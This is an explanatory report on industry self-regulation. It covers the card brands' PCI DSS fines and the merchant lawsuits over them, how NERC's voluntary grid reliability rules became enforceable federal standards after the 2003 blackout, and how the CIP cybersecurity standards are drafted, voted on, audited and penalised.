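Some merchants went to court to challenge the bills they received after a breach. Intruders on the network of Genesco, a shoe and sportswear retailer, used software to capture card data in transit. Visa first fined Genesco's two acquirers, Wells Fargo and Fifth Third Bank, $5,000 each. In early 2013, it charged the two banks another $13.3 million in total for card issuers' operating expenses and losses from counterfeit cards, according to The Fraud Practice's *Retailer Sues Visa in Attempts to Recover Fines for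 Data Breach*. The banks took the money from Genesco's accounts, leaving Genesco to try to recover it. Genesco sued Visa on 7 March 2013. Lemos (2013), in *Visa Sued for Fines Stemming from Genesco Data Breach*, thought the case could be the most significant test of PCI DSS to date.

Genesco argued that it had complied with PCI DSS throughout. The intruders had captured card data that the standard allowed companies to send unencrypted while a purchase awaited approval. Genesco added that Visa's rules permitted the charges only if a violation had made the theft possible and thieves had taken the details of at least 10,000 accounts. Finextra's *Retailer sues Visa over data breach penalties* reports Genesco's claim that neither condition was met. Genesco said there was no evidence of any theft, because its servers restarted regularly and erased the captured data before the intruders could collect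 it.

Genesco claimed that Visa had broken its contracts with the two banks, violated California's law on unfair business practices and enriched itself unjustly. Much depended on whether the $13.3 million was compensation or punishment. Courts generally enforce a sum fixed in a contract if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but they may refuse if its purpose is to punish. *Visa’s fines are punitive, not compensatory* (Dissent, 2013) recounts Genesco's claim that Visa's internal documents treated the charges as penalties. Visa could answer that all but $10,000 of the money was for issuers' costs.

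In November 2013, the judge refused to decide these claims before the two sides had exchanged evidence. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that this left most of the key issues open.

The other dispute involved Cisero's Ristorante and Nightclub in Park City, Utah, run by Stephen and Cissy McComb. In March 2008, Visa told the restaurant's acquirer, U.S. Bank, that a breach there had exposed more than 8,000 card accounts. Visa and Mastercard had identified Cisero's as the place where all the fraudulently used cards had been. This tracing method makes contracts enforceable in the industry. They fined the bank because the restaurant had allegedly stored unencrypted card data on its tills. The bank's processing company, Elavon, took $10,000 from the restaurant's account and in May 2010 sued for $90,000 in fines and fees, according to American Banker's *Merchant Sues Processor and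 Bank After Alleged Breach*.

The McCombs countersued in 2011, after two forensic investigations, and denied that any breach had occurred. They complained that the bank had taken their money without proper notice or a chance to contest the accusation. Schneier on Security's *PCI Lawsuit* (2012) described the case as the first known challenge to the heart of the self-regulated system. The McCombs also argued that the bank and Elavon owed them duties independent of the merchant agreement, according to The Green Sheet's *Cisero's amends counterclaim in Elavon case* (2012). They had amended their countersuit by November 2012, after a ruling that they considered favourable.

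The card companies put the fraud at $1.26 million, or about $150 for each exposed account. The $90,000 claim was 7 per cent of that, so it was hardly excessive if Cisero's was responsible. The stronger complaint was about procedure, because the restaurant lost money before anyone independent had decided whether it was at fault. Neither lawsuit appears to have produced a final judgment on whether card brands may impose such charges, so merchants still have little guidance on how a court would rule.

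Both disputes reflected a wider grievance about who makes the rules. *Eatery Fights Credit Card Fines in Court* (2012), from the convenience store trade association NACS, reported the McCombs' complaint that card companies changed rules without notice and imposed one-sided contracts. Merchants can advise the Council, but they cannot vote on its policy or on the brands' charges, which move some of the cost of fraud from issuers to merchants.

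The brands can reply that somebody has to bear that cost, and that a merchant can do more than an issuer to protect the merchant's tills. Issuers have sometimes considered the payments too small. Fortune's *Target reaches $67 million agreement with Visa over data breach* (2015) reported that a $19 million settlement between Target and Mastercard fell through in 2015 because too few banks accepted it. The later agreement with Visa issuers, worth up to $67 million, comes to at most $1.68 for each of the 40 million stolen cards, though not all were Visa cards. An outside regulator could have heard both sides before setting the amount, though it might not have satisfied them either.

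### Did the standard reduce fraud?

There is little direct evidence on whether PCI DSS reduced breaches or fraud. Rahaman and colleagues cite an estimate by Gemini Advisory, a research firm, that thieves compromised 60 million American payment cards in 2018, fourteen years after the first version of the standard. Verizon's 2024 report cites another firm's finding that malicious software had infected 9,290 online shopping domains at some point in 2022. So card theft remained common, but nobody knows how much there would have been without PCI DSS.

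The card industry also changed the cards. A magnetic stripe carries the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a new code for each transaction, which makes copied data much less useful for counterfeiting, but the chip does not protect a card number typed into a website. Tokenisation replaces the card number with a substitute that works only in a limited setting, such as one shop or one phone, so tokens stolen from a shop's database are of little use elsewhere.

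PCI DSS should make card data harder to steal, while chips and tokens make stolen data less valuable. Either could reduce fraud, so a fall in total fraud doesn't show which one caused it. Suppose thieves steal a million card numbers a year and spend an average of $10 on each, or $10 million in total. Fraud falls to $5 million whether better security halves the number of cards they steal or chips halve what they can spend on each card. Counting breaches instead of fraud would help only in part, because thieves may attack shops less often once the data is worth less, and some breaches go unnoticed.

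A better test would compare merchants just above and just below a threshold in the brands' rules. Mastercard requires a certified assessor for merchants with more than 6 million Mastercard transactions a year, but some merchants with slightly fewer can complete a questionnaire without one. Merchants on either side of the threshold should otherwise be similar, so a lower breach rate just above it would be evidence that stricter checking works. The brands and acquirers have much of the data for this comparison, but no public study appears to have made it.

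## How did voluntary grid reliability rules become federal law?

On 9 November 1965, a blackout cut power to 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. A 1967 bill in Congress would have created a council to coordinate the power companies. It failed, but according to NERC's *Milestones*, it encouraged the industry to form its own council. The Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, also recommended a council. On 1 June 1968, the utilities founded the National Electric Reliability Council, now called NERC, with nine regional organisations under it.

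The new council could build on voluntary guides for running connected transmission systems, which an informal committee of utilities had been writing since 1962 (First and Faugust, 2025, *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*). NERC absorbed the committee in 1980. In 1987 it reissued the guides as operating policies, which distinguished what companies "shall" do from what they "should" do.

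### Peer pressure and its limits

NERC could not punish anyone, so it relied on power companies to press each other to follow the rules. They had good reason to do so, since a failure on one company's lines could black out its neighbours. In the Northeast, the regional council subjected rule-breaking companies to increasing scrutiny from their peers and the public.

Peer pressure was weak, though, because the threat of disconnection was not very credible. A utility that cut its lines to a careless neighbour would lose a source of cheap power and of help in an emergency, whereas a card brand can remove a merchant from its network and lose almost nothing.

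Some western power companies used contracts to make reliability rules binding. After two major blackouts in the West in 1996, members of the regional council signed agreements to pay fines if they broke certain rules. Many also wrote compliance with reliability standards into their wholesale power contracts. These clauses had positive effects, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), but they bound only the companies that signed them.

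Macey, Welton and Wiseman argue in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2024) that self-regulation was adequate while regulated monopolies managed nearly every stage of electricity production. A monopoly could hope to recover its spending on reliability from its customers, and it had no rival to undercut it. During the 1990s, federal policy opened the transmission network to competition. Many companies separated their power stations from their lines, and new firms began to sell power over lines they did not own.

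Competition made some reliability rules expensive to follow. Generators produce real power, which runs equipment, and reactive power, which keeps the voltage on the lines from falling. A generator near its limit can produce more of one only by producing less of the other. Suppose a power station must cut its real output by 50 megawatts for four hours to support the voltage, when power sells for $60 per megawatt-hour. It loses $12,000 in sales. Unlike a monopoly, which would be protecting its own customers, an independent seller would lose that money to protect other companies' customers, and its competitors might not do the same.

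NERC's board first stated in 1992 that compliance should be mandatory. In 1997, a panel that NERC had set up and a US Department of Energy task force both concluded that a competitive market needed enforceable rules and that only Congress could provide them. The panel proposed a self-regulatory organisation under government oversight. Its design drew heavily on the securities industry, where stock exchanges write and enforce rules for their members under a federal commission's supervision.

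Draft bills existed by 1998. They were most contentious on the powers of regional bodies and on how to divide responsibility between the states and the federal government. NERC, its members and the Department of Energy merged the competing drafts, and NERC's board approved the merged text on 1 February 1999. According to First and Faugust, its supporters included the energy company Enron and trade associations for private, public and cooperative utilities, independent power sellers and large industrial customers. Several bills in Congress, including one from the Clinton administration, used the text, but none passed.

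### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The most important rule in running a grid is that it must be able to survive the loss of any one line or generator. After a failure, operators have 30 minutes to adjust the system so that it can survive the next one. On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, broke this rule without knowing it.

Two large generating units near Cleveland were already out of service that day. At 13:31, a third, the 597-megawatt Eastlake 5, shut down. FirstEnergy did not check whether its system could withstand another loss, and it did not routinely run such checks. The system was still secure, but with little margin.

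The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw reliability across the region, might have caught the problem. Its software estimated conditions throughout the network and tested what would happen if a line failed. But an analyst had turned off the software's automatic runs while correcting a data error, then gone to lunch without turning them back on. When his colleagues restarted it at about 14:40, it could not reach a solution because its data did not show that a line in southern Ohio had shut down at 14:02 after touching a tree. The software was not fully working again until 16:04.

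At 14:14, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room also failed, and the operators did not notice. At 15:05, one of the company's 345,000-volt lines touched an overgrown tree and shut down. A second line did the same at 15:32, and then a third. Each time, the remaining lines had to carry more current. A FirstEnergy dispatcher did not realise until 15:42 that the alarms were not working.

By about 15:46, the only way to prevent the blackout was to cut at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load that afternoon. Nobody did, though even that might have been too late. Smaller lines began to fail under the extra load. Just before 16:06, the overloaded Sammis-Star line shut down, which cut the high-voltage path into northern Ohio from the east. The power took other routes and overloaded them, and automatic equipment disconnected lines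 and generators to protect them. Within about six minutes, parts of the northeastern grid had split into separate islands.

The blackout affected about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario. It interrupted 61,800 megawatts of demand, roughly 40 times the amount that FirstEnergy might have cut to prevent it. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the U.S. cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

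### What the investigators found

The day after the blackout began, President George W. Bush and Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, ordered a joint investigation. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found four groups of causes:

- FirstEnergy and its regional council had not understood how vulnerable the Cleveland-Akron area was to a collapse in voltage.
- FirstEnergy's operators did not recognise that their system was deteriorating.
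- The company had let trees grow too close to its lines.
- MISO and PJM, the organisation that oversaw reliability in neighbouring areas, had not given effective support.

The investigators found no sign that a physical or digital attack had caused the blackout. They still made 13 recommendations on physical and cyber security because failed software had contributed to it.

NERC identified seven violations of its rules. FirstEnergy committed four by failing to restore its system to a safe state after the first line was lost, to warn its neighbours, to use its analysis software and to maintain adequate monitoring equipment. MISO committed two by failing to notify other coordinators of the problem and by relying on out-of-date data. MISO and PJM shared the seventh because they lacked joint procedures for emergencies near their common boundary.

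Overgrown trees had disabled three major lines, yet tree trimming was not among the seven violations. NERC's rules required companies to keep their lines fit to carry their rated load, which implies trimming, but set no specific requirements for it. Fines for breaking the existing rules might therefore have done little about the trees. The operators did not know they were breaking the rules that afternoon, so the threat of a penalty could have helped only by persuading the company beforehand to buy better monitoring tools and train its staff. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force claimed only that clear standards with mandatory compliance "might have averted the start" of the blackout.

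The investigators thought many of the weaknesses arose because NERC depended on the industry it was meant to oversee and made decisions by a vote of its members. Some of its standards were so vague that companies could interpret them as they liked. When an audit found a deficiency, nobody could require the company to fix it. MISO also lacked authority over FirstEnergy, which had not signed the agreement that would have granted it.

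The most important of the final report's 46 recommendations was for Congress to make the standards mandatory, with penalties. Bills to do so were already pending.

### From Version 0 to enforceable standards

NERC had to make its existing policies measurable before Congress could put them into force, because a company can be fairly fined only if it can tell whether it has broken a rule. In November 2004, NERC finished turning its operating policies, planning standards and compliance requirements into 90 measurable standards, known as Version 0. Its board adopted them on 8 February 2005, and they took effect on 1 April.

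FERC gave the voluntary rules some legal force before Congress did. Utilities that opened their transmission lines to other companies did so under a tariff, a set of terms that FERC regulates. The tariff already required "Good Utility Practice", and the day after NERC's board adopted Version 0 of its reliability standards, FERC declared that this included following them, according to FMLink's *FERC requires compliance with new reliability standards* (2005). But many city-owned utilities, rural cooperatives and federal power agencies were outside most of FERC's economic regulation, so the tariff covered less of the grid than a law could. NERC still described compliance as voluntary.

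The Energy Policy Act became law on 8 August 2005, almost two years after the blackout. It added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, using NERC's 1999 consensus text almost word for word. The section provided for an Electric Reliability Organization that would write and enforce standards for the bulk-power system, subject to FERC's oversight. The bulk-power system consists of the high-voltage transmission network and the generation needed to keep it reliable, excluding local distribution. The law's definition of a reliability standard also included cybersecurity protection, which gave the CIP standards a legal basis.

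Congress gave FERC 180 days to write the detailed rules. NERC sent FERC draft language within about a week, according to Mondaq (2005). FERC issued the rules as Order 672 on 3 February 2006, a day before the deadline. They explain how an organisation can qualify for the new role and what FERC looks for in a standard. A standard should make clear who must do what, how to judge compliance and what the penalty for a violation could be. It need not be the best possible way to achieve its goal, and it may take account of costs and company size. But FERC warned that it would not accept a standard that merely reflected agreement around the "lowest common denominator".

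NERC applied to become the Electric Reliability Organization on 4 April 2006 and submitted 102 standards for approval, consisting of the 90 from Version 0 and 12 newer ones. FERC certified it on 20 July. By the end of August, the list under review had grown to 107 standards, not counting eight on cybersecurity that FERC considered separately.

FERC issued its decision in March 2007 as Order 693, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007). FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards and left the other 24 pending until it had more information. It also ordered NERC to make significant improvements to 56 of the 83, so only 27 of the 107 passed without such an order. Compliance with the approved standards became mandatory on 18 June 2007.

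FERC could have sent the 56 flawed standards back to NERC, but they would have remained voluntary while NERC revised them. Instead, FERC approved them and ordered changes at the same time, which made them enforceable sooner but meant enforcing some that it considered inadequate.

One of NERC's mandatory standards now covers tree trimming. First and Faugust, lawyers at FERC, report that no contact with trees has caused a cascading blackout since, though they acknowledge that this may be partly luck. The worst tree-contact incident in that time, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers and affected only one neighbouring system. Large blackouts were already rare, so two decades without one caused by trees is encouraging but not strong evidence that the standard works.

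### How section 215 works

Under section 215, NERC's drafting teams prepare each standard, and ten groups of interested parties, such as generators and transmission operators, vote on it. It then goes to NERC's board and finally to FERC, which decides whether it takes effect.

The U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation* requires a standard to be "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise when it applies this test. If NERC's engineers choose one safety margin over another, FERC needs a good reason to disagree. But FERC must judge for itself how a standard affects competition. Otherwise, established companies could write a rule that seemed technical but mainly burdened new rivals.

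FERC cannot write or edit a standard. If it disapproves of one, even in part, it must return it to NERC. It can also order NERC to submit a new or revised standard on a "specific matter". If NERC proposes 20 hours of emergency training a year for operators and FERC thinks 40 are necessary, FERC cannot change the number. It can reject the standard, which leaves no new requirement in force, or approve the 20 hours and order NERC to address its concern in a revised version, though NERC's members might then vote for 30.

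FERC could try to avoid this by ordering NERC to submit a standard that requires exactly 40 hours. *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC* points out that if an order can specify every detail, FERC is in effect writing the standard, which the law does not allow, but if an order can only name a topic, NERC can respond with a weak standard.

FERC has sometimes dealt with this by setting a goal and leaving the details to NERC. In 2022, it ordered NERC to extend its rules to more of the solar, wind and battery installations that had been too small to be covered but could together disrupt the grid. NERC set a size threshold that it estimated would cover about 97.5 per cent of those connected to the bulk-power system. FERC approved the change in 2024.

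### Who has to comply

The law applies to all "users, owners and operators" of the bulk-power system in the United States, except in Alaska and Hawaii. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) notes that these include the city-owned utilities, cooperatives and federal agencies that FERC otherwise mostly does not regulate. A company must follow the rules even if it does not join NERC, whereas it could have avoided the western contracts by not signing them.

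The exact boundary was controversial. NERC proposed to cover equipment that operated at 100,000 volts or more, with some exceptions. FERC at first wanted to go further, but city governments objected that this could burden hundreds of small utilities with little effect on reliability. In Order 693, FERC accepted NERC's definition for an initial period but maintained that its own legal authority extended further. NERC keeps a register of the companies that must comply, which for years had between 1,200 and 1,400 entries and has recently grown to more than 1,800. A company can appeal its inclusion, first within NERC and then to FERC.

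Section 215 also bars NERC and FERC from ordering anyone to build power stations or transmission lines. States can set their own rules for reliable service as long as these do not conflict with NERC's standards, and New York may set stricter ones. American law cannot bind companies in Canada or Mexico, so NERC must seek recognition from the authorities there.

### Penalties, money and independence

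NERC can fine a company only after giving it notice and a chance for a hearing. It has delegated most of this work to regional bodies, which numbered eight in 2007 and now number six. NERC files the penalty and the case record with FERC, and the penalty can take effect no earlier than the 31st day after the filing. The company has 30 days from the filing to request a review, but the request does not suspend the penalty unless FERC agrees. FERC can confirm, change or cancel the penalty, or return the case to NERC. Unlike a bank that Visa charges, a utility can therefore appeal to a body other than the one that penalized it.

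FERC can also investigate and penalize companies without waiting for NERC. In 2025, it set the maximum penalty at $1,584,648 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted 30 days could in theory cost a company about $47.5 million. Fines must be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and take into account the company's efforts to correct it. After a 2008 blackout in Florida, Florida Power & Light settled with NERC and FERC for $25 million.

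When its standards were voluntary, NERC depended on its regional councils for money, and those councils consisted largely of the companies NERC was supposed to oversee. Section 215 requires NERC to spread its charges fairly among the end users of electricity, and FERC reviews its budget every year. Utilities that dislike a strict standard therefore cannot weaken NERC by refusing to fund it.

The law also requires NERC to be independent of the companies that own, operate and use the system, but those companies and other interested parties must have fair representation in choosing its directors, and no one interest should dominate its committees. NERC already had an independent board before 2003, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force still criticised its dependence on the industry. Independent directors can do little if the members control the money and the votes on standards.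 Section 215 changed the funding and added FERC's review, but the industry still votes on drafts. FERC must also approve changes to NERC's own rules and can take action against NERC for failing to do its job.

### Why the conversion succeeded

The 2003 blackout helped make the rules law, but earlier blackouts had not been enough. The 1965 blackout led to a voluntary council. After a blackout in New York City in 1977, Congress let the federal government propose reliability standards, but only voluntary ones, and the government never proposed any. The western blackouts of 1996 led to voluntary agreements on fines. The 2003 blackout was larger, and it came when Congress already had a finished text that much of the industry supported. That text had repeatedly failed to pass before the blackout, so industry support was not enough either. There are too few cases to be sure that both a major blackout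 and industry support were necessary, and section 215 also benefited from being part of a much larger energy law.

The industry had reasons to want binding rules. They would protect careful utilities from careless neighbours, who would have to bear the same costs. Under the NERC text, the industry would also keep drafting the standards. Companies may have preferred this to waiting for a disaster, after which Congress might give that job to a federal agency.

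The case for a common law was especially strong because the companies' systems were physically connected. Ontario had made NERC's rules mandatory on 1 May 2002, more than a year before the blackout, but it still lost power because the failure began in Ohio, where Ontario could not make FirstEnergy follow the rules. State regulators in New York had the same problem.

Congress could rely on an existing regulator and existing rules. FERC already supervised wholesale electricity sales and transmission and knew many of the companies, though it had mainly regulated markets and had to set up a new office for reliability. It also had the help of NERC's engineers and nearly 40 years of the council's rules. The rules were far from perfect and drew 56 orders for improvement, but companies knew them and had been operating under Version 0 for four months when the Act passed. FERC and NERC made 83 standards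 enforceable only 22 months after that. Their later effort to register smaller solar, wind and battery installations was a much narrower change, yet it lasted from 2022 to 2024.

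## How are the grid's cybersecurity standards written and enforced?

NERC's board adopted its first cybersecurity standard, Urgent Action Standard 1200, on 13 August 2003, the day before the Northeast blackout. The standard was meant to last one year, but NERC renewed it twice while the industry drafted a permanent replacement. Companies reported on their own compliance, and nobody could fine them for violating it.

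NERC sent the replacement, a set of eight CIP standards, to FERC in August 2006. FERC approved them under section 215 in January 2008, in Order 706, and told NERC to tighten them. NERC's text had let companies apply the standards with "reasonable business judgment". FERC ordered NERC to remove that phrase, which a company could have used to argue that almost any safeguard cost too much.

Companies could still ask for an exception on technical grounds. Grid equipment often stays in service for decades, and some of it is too old to support modern security controls. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) explains that Order 706 allowed exceptions so that companies would not have to scrap such equipment early. An applicant had to justify the exception, protect the equipment in another way and plan how it would eventually stop needing the exception.

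The early standards protected only the assets that each company identified as critical, which led to a dispute in 2009. Version 5, which FERC approved in Order 791 in November 2013, replaced the companies' judgement with fixed criteria. It took effect for the most important systems in July 2016.

### High, medium and low impact

Version 5 of the NERC CIP standards applies to computers and control devices whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. The owner groups this equipment into systems and classifies each system by how much it could harm the grid if it failed or were misused.

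| Impact | Typical systems | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|
| High | Control centres that run large parts of the grid | The medium-impact duties, plus two different barriers to physical entry and a hands-on test for weaknesses every 36 months |
| Medium | Shared controls at power stations of 1,500 megawatts or more, and equipment at major substations | Background checks every seven years, a review of new security patches every 35 days and a check for weaknesses every 15 months |
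| Low | All other covered systems | A security plan that includes limits on physical and electronic access and a procedure for responding to incidents |

All substations at 500,000 volts or more count as medium impact. For lower-voltage substations, the owner has to add up points. Each line between 300,000 and 499,000 volts scores 1,300, and each line between 200,000 and 299,000 volts scores 700. The substation's control systems are medium impact if the total is more than 3,000 and the lines lead to at least three other substations. For example, a substation with two 345,000-volt lines and one 230,000-volt line, each to a different substation, scores 3,300 and meets both conditions.

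If one of the larger lines operated at 230,000 volts instead, the score would be 2,700 and the systems would be low impact. The owner could then stop reviewing patches every 35 days, although the substation would be only slightly less important. Fixed criteria always produce some odd results near the threshold, but they let an auditor check the classification from a map of the network without arguing with the owner about what is critical.

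Most systems are low impact, according to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026). Each poses little risk alone, but an attacker who took over many at once could do much more damage. FERC and NERC have therefore added requirements for these systems in stages. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023) describes a standard that extended controls on suppliers' remote access to low-impact systems. In March 2026, FERC approved CIP-003-11, which requires companies to verify the identity of remote users, protect their passwords in transit and detect malicious communications.

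Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, told FERC that the new standard was incomplete because it concentrated on detecting intruders and set no requirements for responding to them. Haddad cited Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American infrastructure, as evidence that intruders can remain in a network after they are detected. FERC acknowledged the concern but approved the text unchanged. It pointed out that owners of low-impact systems already need an incident response plan, and encouraged NERC to work on better plans and on timelines for responding.

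### From a request to a ballot

Anyone can ask NERC for a new standard or a change to an existing one, though many projects begin with an order from FERC. NERC's Standards Committee, whose members come from the industry and other interested groups, decides whether to take up the request and appoints a drafting team. Most of the team are engineers and security staff from the companies that will have to comply.

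The committee then publishes the draft for comment, usually for 45 days. Texas RE, the regional body for most of Texas, kept a log of one such project, on computer models of generators. Companies could join the group of voters in the first 30 days and vote in the last ten. The draft failed a ballot in January 2023, with 26.05 per cent in favour.

To pass, a draft needs two-thirds of a weighted vote in which at least three-quarters of the registered voters take part. Each of the ten groups of interested parties has equal weight if at least ten of its members vote yes or no. If fewer do, the group gets a tenth of the full weight for each member who votes yes or no.

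In an invented ballot, 200 transmission owners, 50 generators, 20 large consumers and 4 state regulators vote:

| Group | Votes | In favour | Weight | Weighted votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 200 | 45% | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Generators | 50 | 80% | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Large consumers | 20 | 90% | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| State regulators | 4 | 100% | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Total | 274 | 55% | 3.4 | 2.55 |

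The draft passes with 75 per cent (2.55 divided by 3.4), although only 55 per cent of the voters supported it and most transmission owners opposed it. The weighting stops the largest group from blocking a standard alone. But power companies of various kinds fill several of the ten groups, so they can still defeat a draft that most of them dislike.

After a successful vote, NERC holds a final ballot in which voters can change their votes. The draft then goes to NERC's independent board and, if the board adopts it, to FERC. FERC's review can take longer than a year. NERC submitted CIP-003-11 in December 2024. FERC proposed to approve it nine months later, invited comments, and approved it after another six months.

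### What happens when a ballot fails

NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) reports that more than four in five initial ballots on draft standards failed in each year from 2024 to 2026, much as in the past. Third ballots failed between 50 and 59 per cent of the time in those years, up from 46 per cent before December 2022. If every draft that failed went on to the next ballot, between a quarter and a third of all drafts would still lack approval after three attempts.

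When a draft fails a ballot, the drafting team usually revises it and tries again. NERC attributes the recent failures partly to the number of urgent projects competing for the same experts' attention. Each company needs about 10 hours to comment on a draft every time it goes to a ballot.

If FERC has ordered a standard and the voters will not pass one, NERC's board has special powers under Section 321 of its rules. The board first used them in August 2024, after several ballots had failed on a standard to keep solar, wind and battery installations connected during disturbances. According to NERC's *Board Invokes Special Standards Authority for First Time*, the failures had put a FERC deadline of 4 November at risk.

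The board went further a few months later, over a standard on preparing power stations for cold weather. FERC wanted a revised version by 27 March 2025, but the latest draft had won only 44.54 per cent of the weighted vote, about two points more than the previous one. The board told the Standards Committee to prepare a new text with help from NERC's staff, and allowed 45 days for public comment. It then approved the standard without a successful ballot, as RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard* (2025) reported. So the board can approve a standard without the industry's support when FERC has set a deadline. But it used these powers only after long delays, and the voters can still hold up a standard that FERC has not asked for.

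NERC is changing how it writes standards. In February 2025, its board set up a task force to find ways to write them as fast as new risks emerge. The board accepted the task force's recommendations a year later. Mitchell (2026), in *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*, lists changes including a review of priorities twice a year, a larger pool of experts for drafting teams, simpler ballots and a fast track for urgent projects. NERC sought informal comments on the necessary rule changes from 18 May to 17 June 2026 and expects the new process to be fully in place in the second half of 2027.

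The most controversial change is to voting. Curry writes in *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?* that a body of about 24 members would replace the large groups of voters that now form for each ballot. Companies would have most of their influence earlier, in workshops and consultations, and the ballot would mostly confirm what they had already agreed. Some utilities fear that they will have less say and that the resulting standards will soon need correcting.

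WIRAB (2026), an advisory body for western states and provinces, supported the reform but warned the board not to sacrifice technical rigour for speed. It wanted NERC to use the fast track sparingly and to judge the reform by the quality of the resulting standards. Quality would be a better test than the number of months saved, though it would take years to assess.

### A 90-day deadline and a five-year wait

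Two CIP standards show how much the pace of standard-setting can vary. On 16 April 2013, gunmen attacked Pacific Gas and Electric's Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, cutting communication cables and disabling 17 transformers with gunfire. The company rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, and the attack received little national attention for months. In February 2014, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on it at length, and several senators pressed FERC to act. On 7 March, FERC gave NERC 90 days to submit a standard on physical security.

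NERC shortened its usual comment and voting periods and submitted CIP-014 after 77 days. The standard requires owners of major substations to identify which substations could cause widespread instability or cascading blackouts if attackers disabled them. The owners then plan how to protect those sites, and outsiders review both the assessment and the plan.

The second standard, CIP-015, concerns attackers who are already inside a network, while most earlier rules aimed to keep them out. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, hackers got past such defences by hiding their software in a trusted supplier's update. FERC issued Order 887 in January 2023, telling NERC to require companies to monitor traffic within the networks of their high-impact systems and of medium-impact systems with outside connections. FERC gave NERC 15 months from the order's effective date.

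| Step | Physical security (CIP-014) | Internal network monitoring (CIP-015) |
|---|---|---|
| FERC orders a standard | 7 March 2014 | 19 January 2023 |
| NERC submits it | 23 May 2014 | 24 June 2024 |
| FERC approves it | 20 November 2014 | 26 June 2025 |
| Companies must begin to comply | 1 October 2015 | 1 October 2028 |
| Last group must comply | Not applicable | 1 October 2030 |

The first companies had to comply with CIP-014 about 19 months after FERC's order. For CIP-015, the wait is 68 months, or 92 months for medium-impact systems outside control centres. NERC met both of FERC's deadlines, and drafting accounts for only about 15 months of the difference. Most of the rest comes from the three years or more that companies are given to comply after FERC's approval.

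The comparison makes CIP-014 look somewhat faster than it was. By October 2015, owners only had to finish their first assessment of which substations were critical, and the reviews and security plans came later. Network monitoring also requires equipment at many more sites, and engineers have to install it without disturbing the controls of a working grid. Still, an attacker can use the years this takes to look for a way in. When FERC approved CIP-015 in Order 907, it also told NERC to extend the monitoring to some systems outside the protected networks, such as those that control access. NERC's board adopted that change in June 2026.

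NERC can still move quickly when FERC insists and much of the preparation is complete. On 16 July 2026, FERC gave it until 31 December to submit reliability standards for data centres and other large computing sites, according to POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the proposed standards had passed their final ballot by 15 October, though they still needed approval from NERC's board and FERC. They would apply to sites that draw 50 megawatts or more from lines of at least 100,000 volts. The standards concern sudden changes in the sites' demand for power, not the security of the data inside. NERC had been studying the problem since 2024, and FERC was holding it to a schedule that NERC had proposed.

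### Audits, self-reports and fines

NERC's six regional bodies do most of the checking. At least every three years, they audit the organisations that operate the grid. They audit other companies less regularly, depending on the risk. Auditors compare a company's written procedures with samples of its records. For example, to check whether a utility promptly removes departing employees' access, they can ask for a list of people who left that year and the computer records showing when their accounts closed.

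Companies discover many violations themselves. They are expected to report these to their regional body, and a company that does so can receive a smaller fine. It also submits a mitigation plan, which explains what caused the violation and how the company will correct it and prevent a repeat. The regional body later checks that the company has done the work. If the risk was small, the case usually ends there without a fine.

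When setting penalties in more serious cases, NERC and the regional body consider two ratings that FERC approves along with each standard. One reflects how much a breach of the requirement could endanger the grid, and the other reflects how far the company fell short. NERC and the regional body also consider the company's record, its cooperation and any attempt to hide the problem. Companies normally pay far less than the legal maximum, which was about $1.6 million per violation per day in 2025. Most contested cases end in a settlement.

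The best-known example is a $10 million settlement that NERC filed on 25 January 2019, then the largest penalty for breaking the CIP standards. It covered 127 violations, most of them between 2015 and 2018. The regional bodies rated 13 as serious risks to the grid, 62 as moderate and 52 as minimal. NERC did not name the companies, but news organisations identified them as Duke Energy, one of the largest American utilities, and its subsidiaries.

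The regional bodies found that many of the violations happened because senior executives were not involved enough and different parts of the business did not work together on security. In the settlement, the companies agreed to involve senior leaders more closely, buy better tools for tracking equipment and access, hold yearly compliance drills, and create a central department to oversee compliance.

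The $10 million penalty works out to about $79,000 per violation. Under the 2025 ceiling, NERC could have demanded $201 million for the 127 violations even if each had lasted only a day. If the companies were Duke's, the penalty was less than four hours of the group's 2018 revenue, so by itself it was a weak deterrent to a company of that size. The supervised repairs probably cost more and did more for security, but outsiders have no good way to check either.

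NERC withheld the name because attackers could use a list of a company's weaknesses. Critics replied that customers and investors had a right to know, and that publicity might have been a stronger penalty than the fine. In September 2020, FERC and NERC stopped publishing the details of CIP violations as well as the names, so researchers cannot use later cases to judge whether penalties have become tougher.

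FERC also takes part in CIP audits and publishes general lessons from them, most recently on 13 October 2026. These reports help utilities correct common mistakes, but they do not name companies, so readers cannot tell how any one utility is doing.

### The CIP standards in December 2026

Thirteen CIP standards are in force, CIP-002 to CIP-014. FERC has approved a fourteenth, CIP-015, but nobody has to comply with it yet.

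| Standard | Subject | Approved or proposed changes |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-002 | Sorting systems by impact | Version 8 approved in March 2026 |
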